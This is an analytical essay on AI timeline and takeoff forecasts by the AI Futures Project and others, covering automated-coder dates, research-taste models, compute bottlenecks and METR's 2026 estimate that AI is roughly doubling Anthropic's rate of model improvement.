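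Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave almost the same AC date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, since the forecasters mostly chose their parameters without looking at the results. But Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters, and the authors acknowledged that they might all have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The three methods also set the threshold for AC differently but share projections of computing power, staff and algorithmic progress, so an error in those projections would move all three dates together.

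### Why Kokotajlo's median was earlier than the simple result

Kokotajlo's overall median for the AC was November 2027, six months before the simple formula's May 2028, mainly because the formula keeps the doubling time at 5 months. In the full model, the gain from AI grows roughly exponentially at first, then faster as AI approaches the last coding tasks. Better AI also makes effective compute grow faster, which shortens the wait further. The full model's higher median coding uplift at the AC, 32 instead of 20, partly offsets this. It would add about three and a half months if the doubling time stayed constant.

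The median also came from a weighted mixture of the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods, with ranges for the parameters instead of single values. It includes Kokotajlo's one-month adjustment for the pace of progress relative to AI 2027.

Lifland's median was January 2030, again after allowing for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. Halstead's, in his first published forecast, was January 2029. He found the model overconfident and cut its probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Some of his reasons favored an earlier date. He expected more spending on computing power than the model included, and in early results from the evaluation group P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But he also thought unreliable judgment or poor alignment might hold back an AI that had all the necessary technical skills.

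| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | 2028 | 2030 | |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July 2025 | AGI | | 2033 | |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | | |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 or 2030 | Early to mid-2032 | |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
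| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

By August 2026, both of the original forecasters were back near their April 2025 dates for automated coding, though for a slightly weaker milestone. The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts still were. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

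The August forecasts also predict something slightly different. The forecasters had never made clear whether their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government intervention, and some of them had left these out. From August on, all the dates assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a forecast of when an AC will actually appear should be somewhat later.

### Behind the scenario but ahead of the forecasts

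In April and August 2026, the forecasters moved their dates earlier while reporting that progress was slower than in AI 2027. The two are consistent because the forecasters had already allowed for slower progress than the scenario's in their medians.

In AI 2027, an AC arrives about 21 months after the scenario's publication. Kokotajlo's December median of late 2029 was about 55 months after publication. An AC on that date would mean progress had averaged 0.38 times the scenario's pace (21 ÷ 55). Lifland's forecast of early 2032 implies 0.26 times. The measured pace was about 0.65 times the scenario's up to the end of 2025 and 0.75 times up to August 2026, which is slower than the scenario but much faster than either forecast implies.

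This comparison would mean little if the forecasters had expected a fast start followed by a slowdown. Kokotajlo partly expected this because he thought the boost from reinforcement learning would fade. But each month without a slowdown was evidence against that view, and by April he had seen enough to shorten his estimate of the doubling time.

Even in August, all three medians were later than the mid-2027 date implied by a steady pace of 0.75, which left room for slower progress. By November, Lifland and colleagues had moved their forecasts earlier again, after estimating how much AI was already speeding up overall progress. In Kokotajlo's August model, there was less than a 4% chance of reaching that speedup so soon.

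## Would a late coder mean an equally late superintelligence?

A coder that arrives a few months late should delay superintelligence by about the same number of months. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the length of takeoff depends mainly on how much research remains once AI can do all the coding, and on how much AI speeds that research up. Neither changes much if the coder is less than a year late. A delay of many years would affect the length of takeoff more, because computing power would probably be growing more slowly by then. Takeoff could also take longer if the coder is late because AI research is harder than expected, since the remaining research would probably be harder too.

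### From human years to calendar months

The April 2025 takeoff supplement splits takeoff into three steps. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long the company's human researchers would need without AI help or additional chips. They then divided this time by the uplift to software research output, which grows during the step.

| Step | Human-only time (80% range) | Uplift at start and end | Median calendar time |
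|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of zero | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

If the uplift rises exponentially with the share of the work completed, the division comes to

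calendar time = human-only time × (1/start − 1/end) ÷ ln(end ÷ start)

For the second step this is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) ÷ ln 10 = 0.30 years, or a little under four months. The initial uplift has a larger effect than the final uplift because most of the time passes during the slowest part of the step. Halving the initial uplift to 12.5 lengthens the step to almost six months, while halving the final uplift to 125 lengthens it to only four and a half months.

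The three medians add up to about nine months, which is the gap between March and December 2027 in the story. The simulation's median was longer, at 13 months, because each step could take decades more than its median but only a few months less.

The human-only times are mostly guesses, and a small change in one can have a large effect on the next. To get 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that humans would need ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to reach the SAR, which increases total research by half. They defined the next gap as twice as large, so total research has to increase by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19 years. If the first gap had taken ten years instead of five, the same reasoning would give 60 years.

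The estimated research speedups rest partly on small surveys. A superhuman coder might write code 100 times as fast, but Kokotajlo and Lifland thought research would go only about five times as fast. The gains would come from catching bugs before an experiment starts, stopping failed experiments early and giving the best project all the chips for a while. For the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), they tried three methods, which gave speedups of 417, 26 and 24. They rejected the first as too high and settled on 25.

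### Why research taste matters more than coding

The model of December 2025 replaced these fixed steps with a continuous simulation. After the automated coder (AC), *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* follows AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Research effort is the product of two things:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

More coding labour raises only throughput, and the company eventually runs short of computing power for experiments. Lifland told AXRP that, as he recalled, unlimited coding labour would multiply research output by about 15 in the model. Better research taste produces more progress from the same chips. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes the extreme case, in which a researcher has enough taste to work out the next design from past experiments without running new ones.

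In the simulation, a median researcher at the company has a taste of 1 and one of the very best has 3.7. AIs' taste improves as effective compute grows, and they replace the researchers they surpass. This helps little at first, because the AIs are replacing the weakest researchers. Progress speeds up once everyone relies on the AIs' taste, which keeps improving past that of the best human. The forecasters estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI had moved through the human range in other skills. Kwa doubted that the formula was reliable far beyond that range. It implies that a researcher three times as far above the median as the company's best would have 50 times the median taste, and no such researcher is known.

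METR's simpler model doesn't separate research taste from coding. It can forecast the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) but not what follows, and Kwa noted that takeoff could be faster than the model suggests if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Two numbers, β and m, determine whether better taste alone can make progress accelerate. To make its algorithms ten times as efficient, a company must multiply its total research to date by 10^β. That tenfold gain in efficiency improves its AIs' taste by a factor of 10^m.

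Doubling taste therefore requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(β/m). The research also goes twice as fast as it did before the previous doubling. Each doubling takes b times as long as the one before, where

b = 2^(β/m) ÷ 2

If m is larger than β, b is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. In Lifland's median settings from December 2025, β was 0.315 and m was 0.248. Total research had to grow 2.4-fold for each doubling of taste, so b was about 1.2 and each doubling took 20% longer than the last. In the April 2025 takeoff model, b was about 0.7.

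Suppose the first doubling takes six months. At b = 0.7, the first four doublings take 15 months, and all later doublings combined would take another five months if nothing else limited them. At b = 1.2, the first four take 32 months and the fifth takes another year.

Lifland's settings were uncertain enough that doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations. In 17% of the simulations, they shortened at least as quickly as in the April 2025 model. Takeoff could be fairly fast even when doublings didn't get shorter, because the company also gains chips and better AI coders.

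In August 2026, early results from P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise his estimates of how fast AI's taste improves and how much better the best researchers are than the median. The table shows roughly what the forecasters' settings imply. The last column is a rough calculation that keeps β at 0.315 for everyone and assumes Lifland's earlier settings correspond to m = 0.248.

| Forecaster | Rate at which AI's taste improves (model setting) | Taste of the best researchers, relative to the median | Approximate b |
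|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

On this calculation, modest disagreements about taste put Lifland on one side of the threshold and Kokotajlo and Halstead on the other. That would help explain why Kokotajlo expects a faster takeoff.

### How long the forecasters expect takeoff to last

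According to Kwa's summary of the December 2025 model, Kokotajlo's own median for the time from an AC to superintelligence was a year and a half, and Lifland's was two years. By the February 2026 grading, Kokotajlo expected about one year. All of these are shorter than the simulation's results, which Kwa reported as a median of about five years with Lifland's settings.

Lifland shortened the simulation's takeoff mainly because the simulation leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the rest of the economy. He also thought companies with plenty of AI labour would move to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. He raised the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years from 43% to 60%, but the chance of one shorter than a year only from 26% to 30%, since new chips take time to build. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment, and trusted the model less about takeoff than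 about the date of the coder. He didn't expect much evidence on takeoff to appear during 2026.

The date for AGI can move further than the date for the coder. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland's median moved about two years later for the coder and about four years later for AGI, largely because the new model had a slower takeoff. But in April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates for both the coder and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) about a year and a half earlier.

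In August 2026, the takeoff model changed again to include the time a company needs to train a new AI before it benefits from a better algorithm. Previously, a better algorithm made the simulated company's AI more capable immediately. The change made takeoff somewhat longer and very fast takeoffs less likely. Training time matters most when improvements come quickly. If researchers find a month's worth of improvements every week, a two-month training run delays the use of many of them.

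Halstead suspected that the simulation missed other delays of this kind, so in a quarter of his runs he set a minimum of six months between the AC and TED-AI. He also thought the simulation underestimated how much AI would help make chips. To allow for that, he capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability.

### What a later start changes

The formula in the April 2025 supplement contains no calendar date, so if the coder arrives eight months late and everything else stays the same, superintelligence also arrives eight months late. This matches the earlier result that research feedback alone leaves a lag unchanged.

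In practice, the supply of chips and researchers depends on the date. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that investment, chip production and hiring could not keep growing at recent rates into the 2030s unless AI automated much of the economy first. A takeoff that begins after growth slows gets less help from new chips.

After Kwa noticed that a setting that delays the coder also lengthens takeoff, from 2.7 years to more than four, one of the model's builders delayed the coder to around 2040 in three different ways. Takeoff lasted four years and two or three months each time, and the builder attributed most of the increase to slower growth in computing power. If the coder in Kwa's faster run arrived around 2031, close to what Lifland's settings gave at the time, a nine-year delay added about a year and a half to takeoff, or two months for each year of delay. At this rate, an eight-month delay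 would add little more than a month, though the effect would be larger if growth in computing power fell sharply in 2027 or 2028.

Kokotajlo suggested that a late coder could instead lead to an extremely fast takeoff. If the coder takes many years to arrive, companies will have accumulated vast numbers of chips by then. The first method that works will probably also waste computing power, so the new AI researchers could easily find ways to make it more efficient.

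The 2040 runs don't test Kokotajlo's argument. They delayed the coder by raising the effective compute it needs, so the extra chips went toward meeting that requirement. The argument applies best when companies already have enough chips but are missing an idea. Whether companies lack chips or an idea, a delay of a few months leaves little time for unused capacity to build up.

A late coder is also evidence about how hard AI research is. In the December 2025 simulations, b was below 0.7 in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs with a superhuman coder in 2027. Lifland explained on AXRP that if the coder comes soon, it must have needed relatively little compute and algorithmic progress, and the later milestones probably need relatively little too. Kokotajlo and Lifland had reasoned similarly in 2025, when they thought most barriers that could keep the SAR out of reach in 2027 would also have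 prevented a superhuman coder by March 2027.

Some of this correlation comes from the forecasters' assumption, which seems reasonable, that AIs which improve quickly at coding also tend to improve quickly at research taste. If AI gains less than expected from each increase in compute, a forecaster should therefore push back the date for superintelligence by more than the date for the superhuman coder. A datacentre opening late is little evidence about how hard research is, so it doesn't give the same reason to expect a longer takeoff. The comparison in the simulations is also between 2027 and dates mostly in the 2030s, so a delay of a few months should change the expected length of takeoff only slightly.

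### Whether experiments would hold back takeoff

Many critics of fast takeoff expect the computing power available for experiments to limit its speed, however much research labour AI supplies. Erdil and Barnett, whose arguments Kokotajlo and Lifland answered in their supplement, express this using r, the number of times research output doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Progress on a fixed supply of chips accelerates only if r is above 1. Erdil and Barnett thought r was probably near or below 1 after allowing for experiments and data. If it started above 1, they expected it to fall below 1 before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

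Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates implied an r of 4. Davidson had used 2 in 2022 and since lowered it to 1.2. They argued that Davidson's method missed part of the gain because it measured how much less compute new algorithms needed to match old results. New algorithms also do things that old ones could hardly do with any amount of compute, much as no amount of study would let the world chess champion beat the best chess program.

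Their later work moved closer to the critics' view. In the December 2025 model, the ratio m/β corresponds to r for research taste, and Lifland's median estimates give a ratio of 0.79. Erdil and Barnett's view was therefore close to Lifland's central case for taste alone, although the simulation also adds chips and AI coders.

How hard the limit bites depends on whether labour can replace computing power. The simulation combines them in a standard formula from economics:

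throughput = [w × compute^ρ + (1 − w) × coding labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here w is the weight on compute, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 0, more labour always helps. The further ρ falls below zero, the sooner extra labour stops helping. The forecasters' median for ρ was −0.155. The table holds compute fixed and sets w to 0.66, which roughly reproduces Lifland's limit of 15. Coding labour is measured after the losses from working in parallel.

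| ρ | Throughput with 100 times the coding labour | Throughput with unlimited coding labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 times | No limit |
| −0.155 | 3.4 times | 15 times |
| −0.5 | 2.1 times | 2.3 times |
| −1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

A value of −0.5 would still let coding automation double the number of useful experiments, but would allow almost no further gain. The evidence can't rule out this value. Kwa noted that the forecasters' estimates came from questions about human researchers, such as how they would do with ten times the compute or unlimited labour. The answers may not apply to a workforce of superhuman AIs, which might learn to run experiments with much less compute.

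The OpenAI survey that Tadepalli used to estimate uplift gives some newer evidence on the trade-off between compute and labour. If losing 30% of a team's compute is as bad as losing 40% of its headcount, cutting compute hurts more than cutting staff by the same percentage. But the survey covered cuts to teams' existing resources, while takeoff depends on what happens when labour grows a hundredfold and compute doesn't.

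Kokotajlo and Lifland's main reply was that taste multiplies throughput. If throughput can rise at most 15-fold, a tenfold improvement in taste still gives 150 times the research progress. They made the same argument against a version of the objection based on Amdahl's law. In that version, if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can go at most ten times as fast as before. This is true if the researchers keep doing the same work. But if they choose experiments that are twice as valuable, they make twice the progress even if each one takes just as long to run.

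The reply is sound, but it depends on taste improving far beyond that of the best humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was room for at least a thousandfold improvement. Part of their evidence was a survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company staffed only by its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers, with a factor of 3.25 coming from choosing experiments. This suggests that taste varies a lot among people, but it is weak evidence of how much better than people an AI could become.

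### Work that is hard to score

Programmers can run tests to see whether code works, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was good. AI companies train their models partly by rewarding success, so an AI might master coding long before it acquires good judgment about research. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from the superhuman coder to the SAR would require solving a scientific problem of this sort, which they thought would take humans two to 15 years.

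With an uplift rising from 5 to 25, 15 human years take about 18 months. But if poor judgment holds the AI back, the uplift may stay near 5 until someone solves the problem. In that case, 15 human years take three calendar years. Possible solutions include asking an AI to predict an experiment's result before the experiment runs, or giving it old data and asking which research directions later succeeded. P-Zero Research found that Claude Opus 5 matched experts at research taste, which is encouraging, although the finding covers only tasks with checkable answers.

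### Data from outside AI research

Tadepalli's objection concerns the step from the SAR to TED-AI. An AI that can do all of AI research may still lack the data to match experts in other fields, and faster AI research might not help collect it. Tadepalli had not studied the question closely enough to take a firm position, but observed that a speedup in AI research isn't evidence against the view that AI will stall before it masters other fields.

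The AI Futures Project's models leave out much of this problem. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected many research skills to transfer. They allowed about half as much progress for extending AI research skills to every other cognitive task as for getting from the SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher. The December 2025 model converts skill at AI research into general ability by a method that its builders call very rough, and it assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. It also sets a demanding standard for TED-AI, which must be able to automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

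Dividing human years by an uplift doesn't work for data that takes a fixed amount of calendar time to collect. In the April 2025 supplement, the last 95 human years before superintelligence take two months. If companies also had to spend a year gathering results from laboratories, hospitals or law firms, and couldn't begin until this step started, the step would take 14 months. An uplift of 2,000 instead of 250 would make almost no difference.

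This limit could also shorten or remove a delay. Suppose companies are already collecting the data and will have enough by the end of 2029, whatever happens in AI research. A SAR would have to wait for the data whether it arrived in August 2027 or April 2028, so TED-AI would arrive at about the same time in both cases. But if collection can begin only once a SAR exists to direct it, the full eight-month delay remains.

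The forecast of November 2026 makes a long wait unlikely. Lifland and colleagues expected the SAR in 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Tadepalli's objection is a better reason to doubt the TED-AI forecast than the SAR forecast.

### Deliberate slowdowns

All the dates the forecasters have published since August 2026 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. This assumption matters most for takeoff, because that is when companies and governments would have the strongest reasons to intervene. In *AI 2027*, the committee's October vote on whether to slow down comes after the SAR and before superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues used their November forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments took that advice, superintelligence could come years after the coder, even if a fast takeoff were technically possible.

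A short pause would have a much smaller effect. In the ending of AI 2027 where the committee votes to slow down, the company can use only a few months' lead to make its AI safer. Lifland told AXRP that the writers tried for some time to write an ending with a longer slowdown, but had trouble finding one that seemed realistic.

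## Has AI research automation made up the lost time?

AI may now be speeding up AI research more than *AI 2027* expected for late 2026, even though AI's measured abilities were still behind the scenario in August. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. The AI Futures Project calculated that the speedup from AI was about five months ahead of the scenario, and forecast a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. Its calculation depends heavily on AI's share of the total speedup, and most of the evidence about that share is secret.

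### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

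The main public evidence is a graph of AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the tests it combines have clear goals and checkable answers. The best score rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year after that, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). METR put the new rate at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

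METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, for example about how hard each test is. It got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The answer also depends on how one draws the trend. With only Anthropic's public models, one could argue that scores jumped once, when the larger Mythos models arrived, and otherwise rose at the same rate as before. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models rule this out, and noted that recent ones had raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times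 the earlier one also fit well. If that is right, progress has sped up, but part of the past year's gain came from a one-time jump.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration, and called this very uncertain. It thought other causes probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence. The public can check the curve behind the 1.9, but has to rely on METR's judgment for most of the 80%.

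Anthropic's estimates were similar. Its public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in mid-July.

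### From twice as fast to five months ahead

To compare this with AI 2027, Lifland and colleagues needed the part of the acceleration that comes from AI. They put it at 1.7, meaning that AI alone would make overall progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. A simple calculation gives the same number:

AI-attributable acceleration = 1 + AI's share × (total acceleration − 1)

With METR's figures this is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. The table shows how much it changes with other values.

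| Total acceleration | If 80% is due to AI | If 50% is due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

The forecasters then adjusted their simulation to roughly follow the scenario and checked when AI's help reached the same level. According to 新智元, it did so in the simulation in about April 2027, five months after METR's report.

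The lead looks smaller when measured by the multipliers printed in the story. If algorithms supply half of normal progress, an overall speed of 1.7 requires algorithmic progress to be 2.4 times as fast. The story passes that point around January 2027, between Agent-1's algorithmic multiplier of 2 and Agent-2's of 3, so the lead is only about two months. If the total acceleration is instead 1.9 and AI accounts for half of the increase, AI makes overall progress 1.45 times as fast. The story reaches the same overall speed at the end of 2026, when its algorithmic multiplier is 1.9, so reality is roughly on schedule. If the total acceleration is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, reality is several months behind.

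### Ahead in speed, behind in level

The pace of about 75% that the AI Futures Project reported in the summer and the factor of 1.7 can both be right. The pace measures how far AI had come since April 2025, and the factor measures how much AI is speeding up progress now. Progress can be behind the scenario's schedule and still be faster now than the schedule requires.

If the 75% pace held until early November, AI had by then reached the stage that the scenario placed in June 2026, nearly five months late. Yet it was already helping researchers as much as AI does in April 2027 in the simulated scenario. AI with a given set of test scores may be much more useful to researchers than AI 2027 assumed, or the graded predictions may be a poor guide to the skills that matter most for research.

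If the world is behind the scenario but progressing faster, it catches up only gradually. In November 2026, overall progress in the scenario is about 1.4 times as fast as normal. At 1.7 times normal speed, the world would cover about 1.2 months of the scenario every month and need about two years to make up five months. It would catch up far sooner if AI's help kept growing on a path five months ahead of the scenario. In January 2027, that help would reach the level of the scenario's June, when overall progress is more than five times as fast as normal, and most of the gap could close within a couple of months.

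The August grading is slightly at odds with METR's main estimate. If progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, it should have gained on the scenario, whose own speed rises from about 1.25 to 1.45 during 2026. But the gradings imply that progress in 2026 was slightly slower than in the scenario, which fits METR's 1.4 for all developers better than its 1.9 for Anthropic. However, the gradings also cover things like valuations and public attention, so they are a poor test of how fast one company's models are improving.

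### Keeping the simulations that fit

Less than three months before METR's report, the AI Futures Project had published forecasts from its simulation. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026.

The simulation runs many times, each time with different values for uncertain quantities such as how quickly AI's research taste improves. Lifland and colleagues updated it by discarding the runs that don't match METR's estimate and looking at what happens next in the rest. Out of 1,000 runs of Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 40 would reach 1.7 by November. This filtering favors combinations of values that produce the observed speedup, so the forecasters don't have to choose new values by hand.

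In the matching runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is February 2027, six months earlier than in the story. The date is so early partly because AIs in these runs already have good research taste. In the median run, their taste matched that of the company's median human researcher in September 2026.

The forecasters also tried keeping only runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026. This gave a later date because it removed many of the fastest-growing runs, which reach a SAR soonest. Going from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is already very fast, since the part due to AI grows from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. But the runs that reach 1.7 by November typically grow even faster.

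The February 2027 date is therefore fragile. It is based on outcomes to which the model gave a very low probability, and the model may have errors that filtering can't fix. Lifland and colleagues examined changes to the model's parameters and equations but reached no strong conclusion about why it had failed.

Filtering also treats the 1.7 as known, when it is a rough estimate. As an invented example, suppose that before METR's report a forecaster gave a 4% chance to a true speedup of 1.7 and a 30% chance to 1.3. Suppose also that METR had a 50% chance of reporting what it did if the true speedup were 1.7, and a 15% chance if it were 1.3. The odds of 1.7 against 1.3 are then 0.04 × 0.5 to 0.30 × 0.15, or 2 to 4.5. The report would have made 1.7 much more plausible, but 1.3 would still be more than twice as likely. A forecaster who trusts METR's private evidence more would shift further toward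 1.7.

### The simpler extrapolations

The AI Futures Project compared the filtered simulation with several simpler methods. Most of them extend a recent trend without allowing for further speedup from automation.

| Method | Date for a SAR | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered simulation, 1.7 in November | February 2027 | Uses only runs the model considered unlikely |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Ignores further speedup from automation |
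| Software research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | Depends on when AI's help began |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Relies on the company's own data |
| Davidson's simple model | Sometime in 2027 | Assumes that better software alone can sustain the acceleration |
| Staff's self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Employees may overestimate the help |

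The two dates for research taste differ because the later one allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The estimate for uplift per index point is December if staff reported past uplift accurately, but July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, because the same increase must then have happened more quickly.

The straight-line projection of research taste is the most persuasive of these because it does not depend on further feedback. If AI's taste keeps improving at only its recent rate, a SAR still arrives in 2027. But the methods are less independent than they appear in the table. Most use data from Anthropic, so an error in those data would move several dates together.

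Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, also extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, Todd projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and would be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

### The November forecasts

On 10 November, all the forecasters who signed the update expected a SAR in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI down substantially. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had been the most bullish of them, with a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

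In the scenario, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives in August 2027, so an arrival at any time in 2027 would be at most four months late and might be early. A SAR can also do all of a company's coding, so the coding milestones would have to be reached by then too. For these forecasters, almost none of the delay from 2025 remained in the later dates.

### Cotra's route to a tenfold uplift

Doubling the pace of overall progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used METR's estimate to infer how much AI must be helping researchers.

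Better algorithms supply only part of normal progress, so they must improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. When they supply half, the sum is

2 = ½ × 1 + ½ × 3

so algorithmic progress has to triple. If algorithms supply two thirds, a factor of 2.5 is enough. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's part in it.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that they matter equally, in the form

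algorithmic progress = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If experiment compute stays on its usual trend, labour has to rise 4 to 9 times, the square of the improvement in algorithmic progress. The table shows the same calculation for other speedups, assuming algorithms supply half of normal progress.

| AI-attributable acceleration | Algorithmic progress | Uplift to research labour |
|---|---|---|
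| 1.1 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2.0 | 3.0 times | 9.0 times |

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which happens sooner when progress is faster. The company's human staff is growing only at the old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labour to keep progress at the new speed. Cotra guessed that the uplift needed by now was about 10, but stressed that it could be substantially higher or lower.

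That is close to the 12-fold uplift Anthropic's staff reported in October. Cotra also explained that a tenfold uplift means each researcher gets ten days of thinking, reading and coding done in one day, which would achieve much more than a team ten times as large.

This chain of reasoning is valid, but each step magnifies errors in the previous one. For example, lowering the speedup from 2 to 1.4 cuts the required labour uplift from 9 to about 3.

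### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings and calculated that making researchers seven times as fast would explain a speedup from AI of about 1.6. By 22 November, Tadepalli thought a sevenfold increase in researchers' speed was implausible.

The argument uses the definition of uplift in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A company has a fourfold uplift if it would be equally happy to have no AI but have technical staff who could work four hours in every hour. Using this definition, Tadepalli calculated that a company with a sevenfold uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than go without frontier AI. Tadepalli thinks few researchers would agree to that trade.

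The 98% figure follows if making everyone seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many people, because one forty-ninth is about 2%. By the same rule, Cotra's tenfold uplift would be worth having 100 times as many people, and a company would rather lose 99% of its researchers than give up AI.

By contrast, Tadepalli used OpenAI's survey of its researchers to derive a labour uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12. Tadepalli accepted that the true effect is probably larger.

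Staff polls may exaggerate how much AI increases productivity. Anthropic's employees reported their uplift by adding emoji to a Slack message, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. Tadepalli thought people asked for a multiple might say "12 times" when they would never say they were 1,100% more productive. Staff may also remember the tasks where AI helped most. Tadepalli wrote a review of METR's report in eight hours instead of about forty, but didn't become five times as productive at everything. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

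### How much experiment compute could explain

METR did not publicly rule out experiment compute as a cause of the acceleration. According to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the share of the acceleration due directly to AI falls below 50% after accounting for the extra chips that a company would give to more productive researchers.

Tadepalli used a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If software supplies two thirds of normal progress, a simple formula reproduces most of Tadepalli's figures:

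overall speed = ⅓ + ⅔ × labour uplift^0.55 × extra experiment compute^0.45

The table uses it to find the labour uplift that would explain METR's two estimates of the acceleration, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

| Experiment compute, relative to its trend | Labour uplift needed for 1.9 | Labour uplift needed for 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| On trend | 4.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Twice the trend | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |
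| Four times the trend | 1.5 times | None |

The skeptical case is therefore consistent. The factor of 1.3 from OpenAI's survey is enough to explain progress 1.4 times as fast as before if Anthropic has twice the experiment compute one would expect. It falls well short of explaining progress 1.9 times as fast unless experiment compute has grown enormously.

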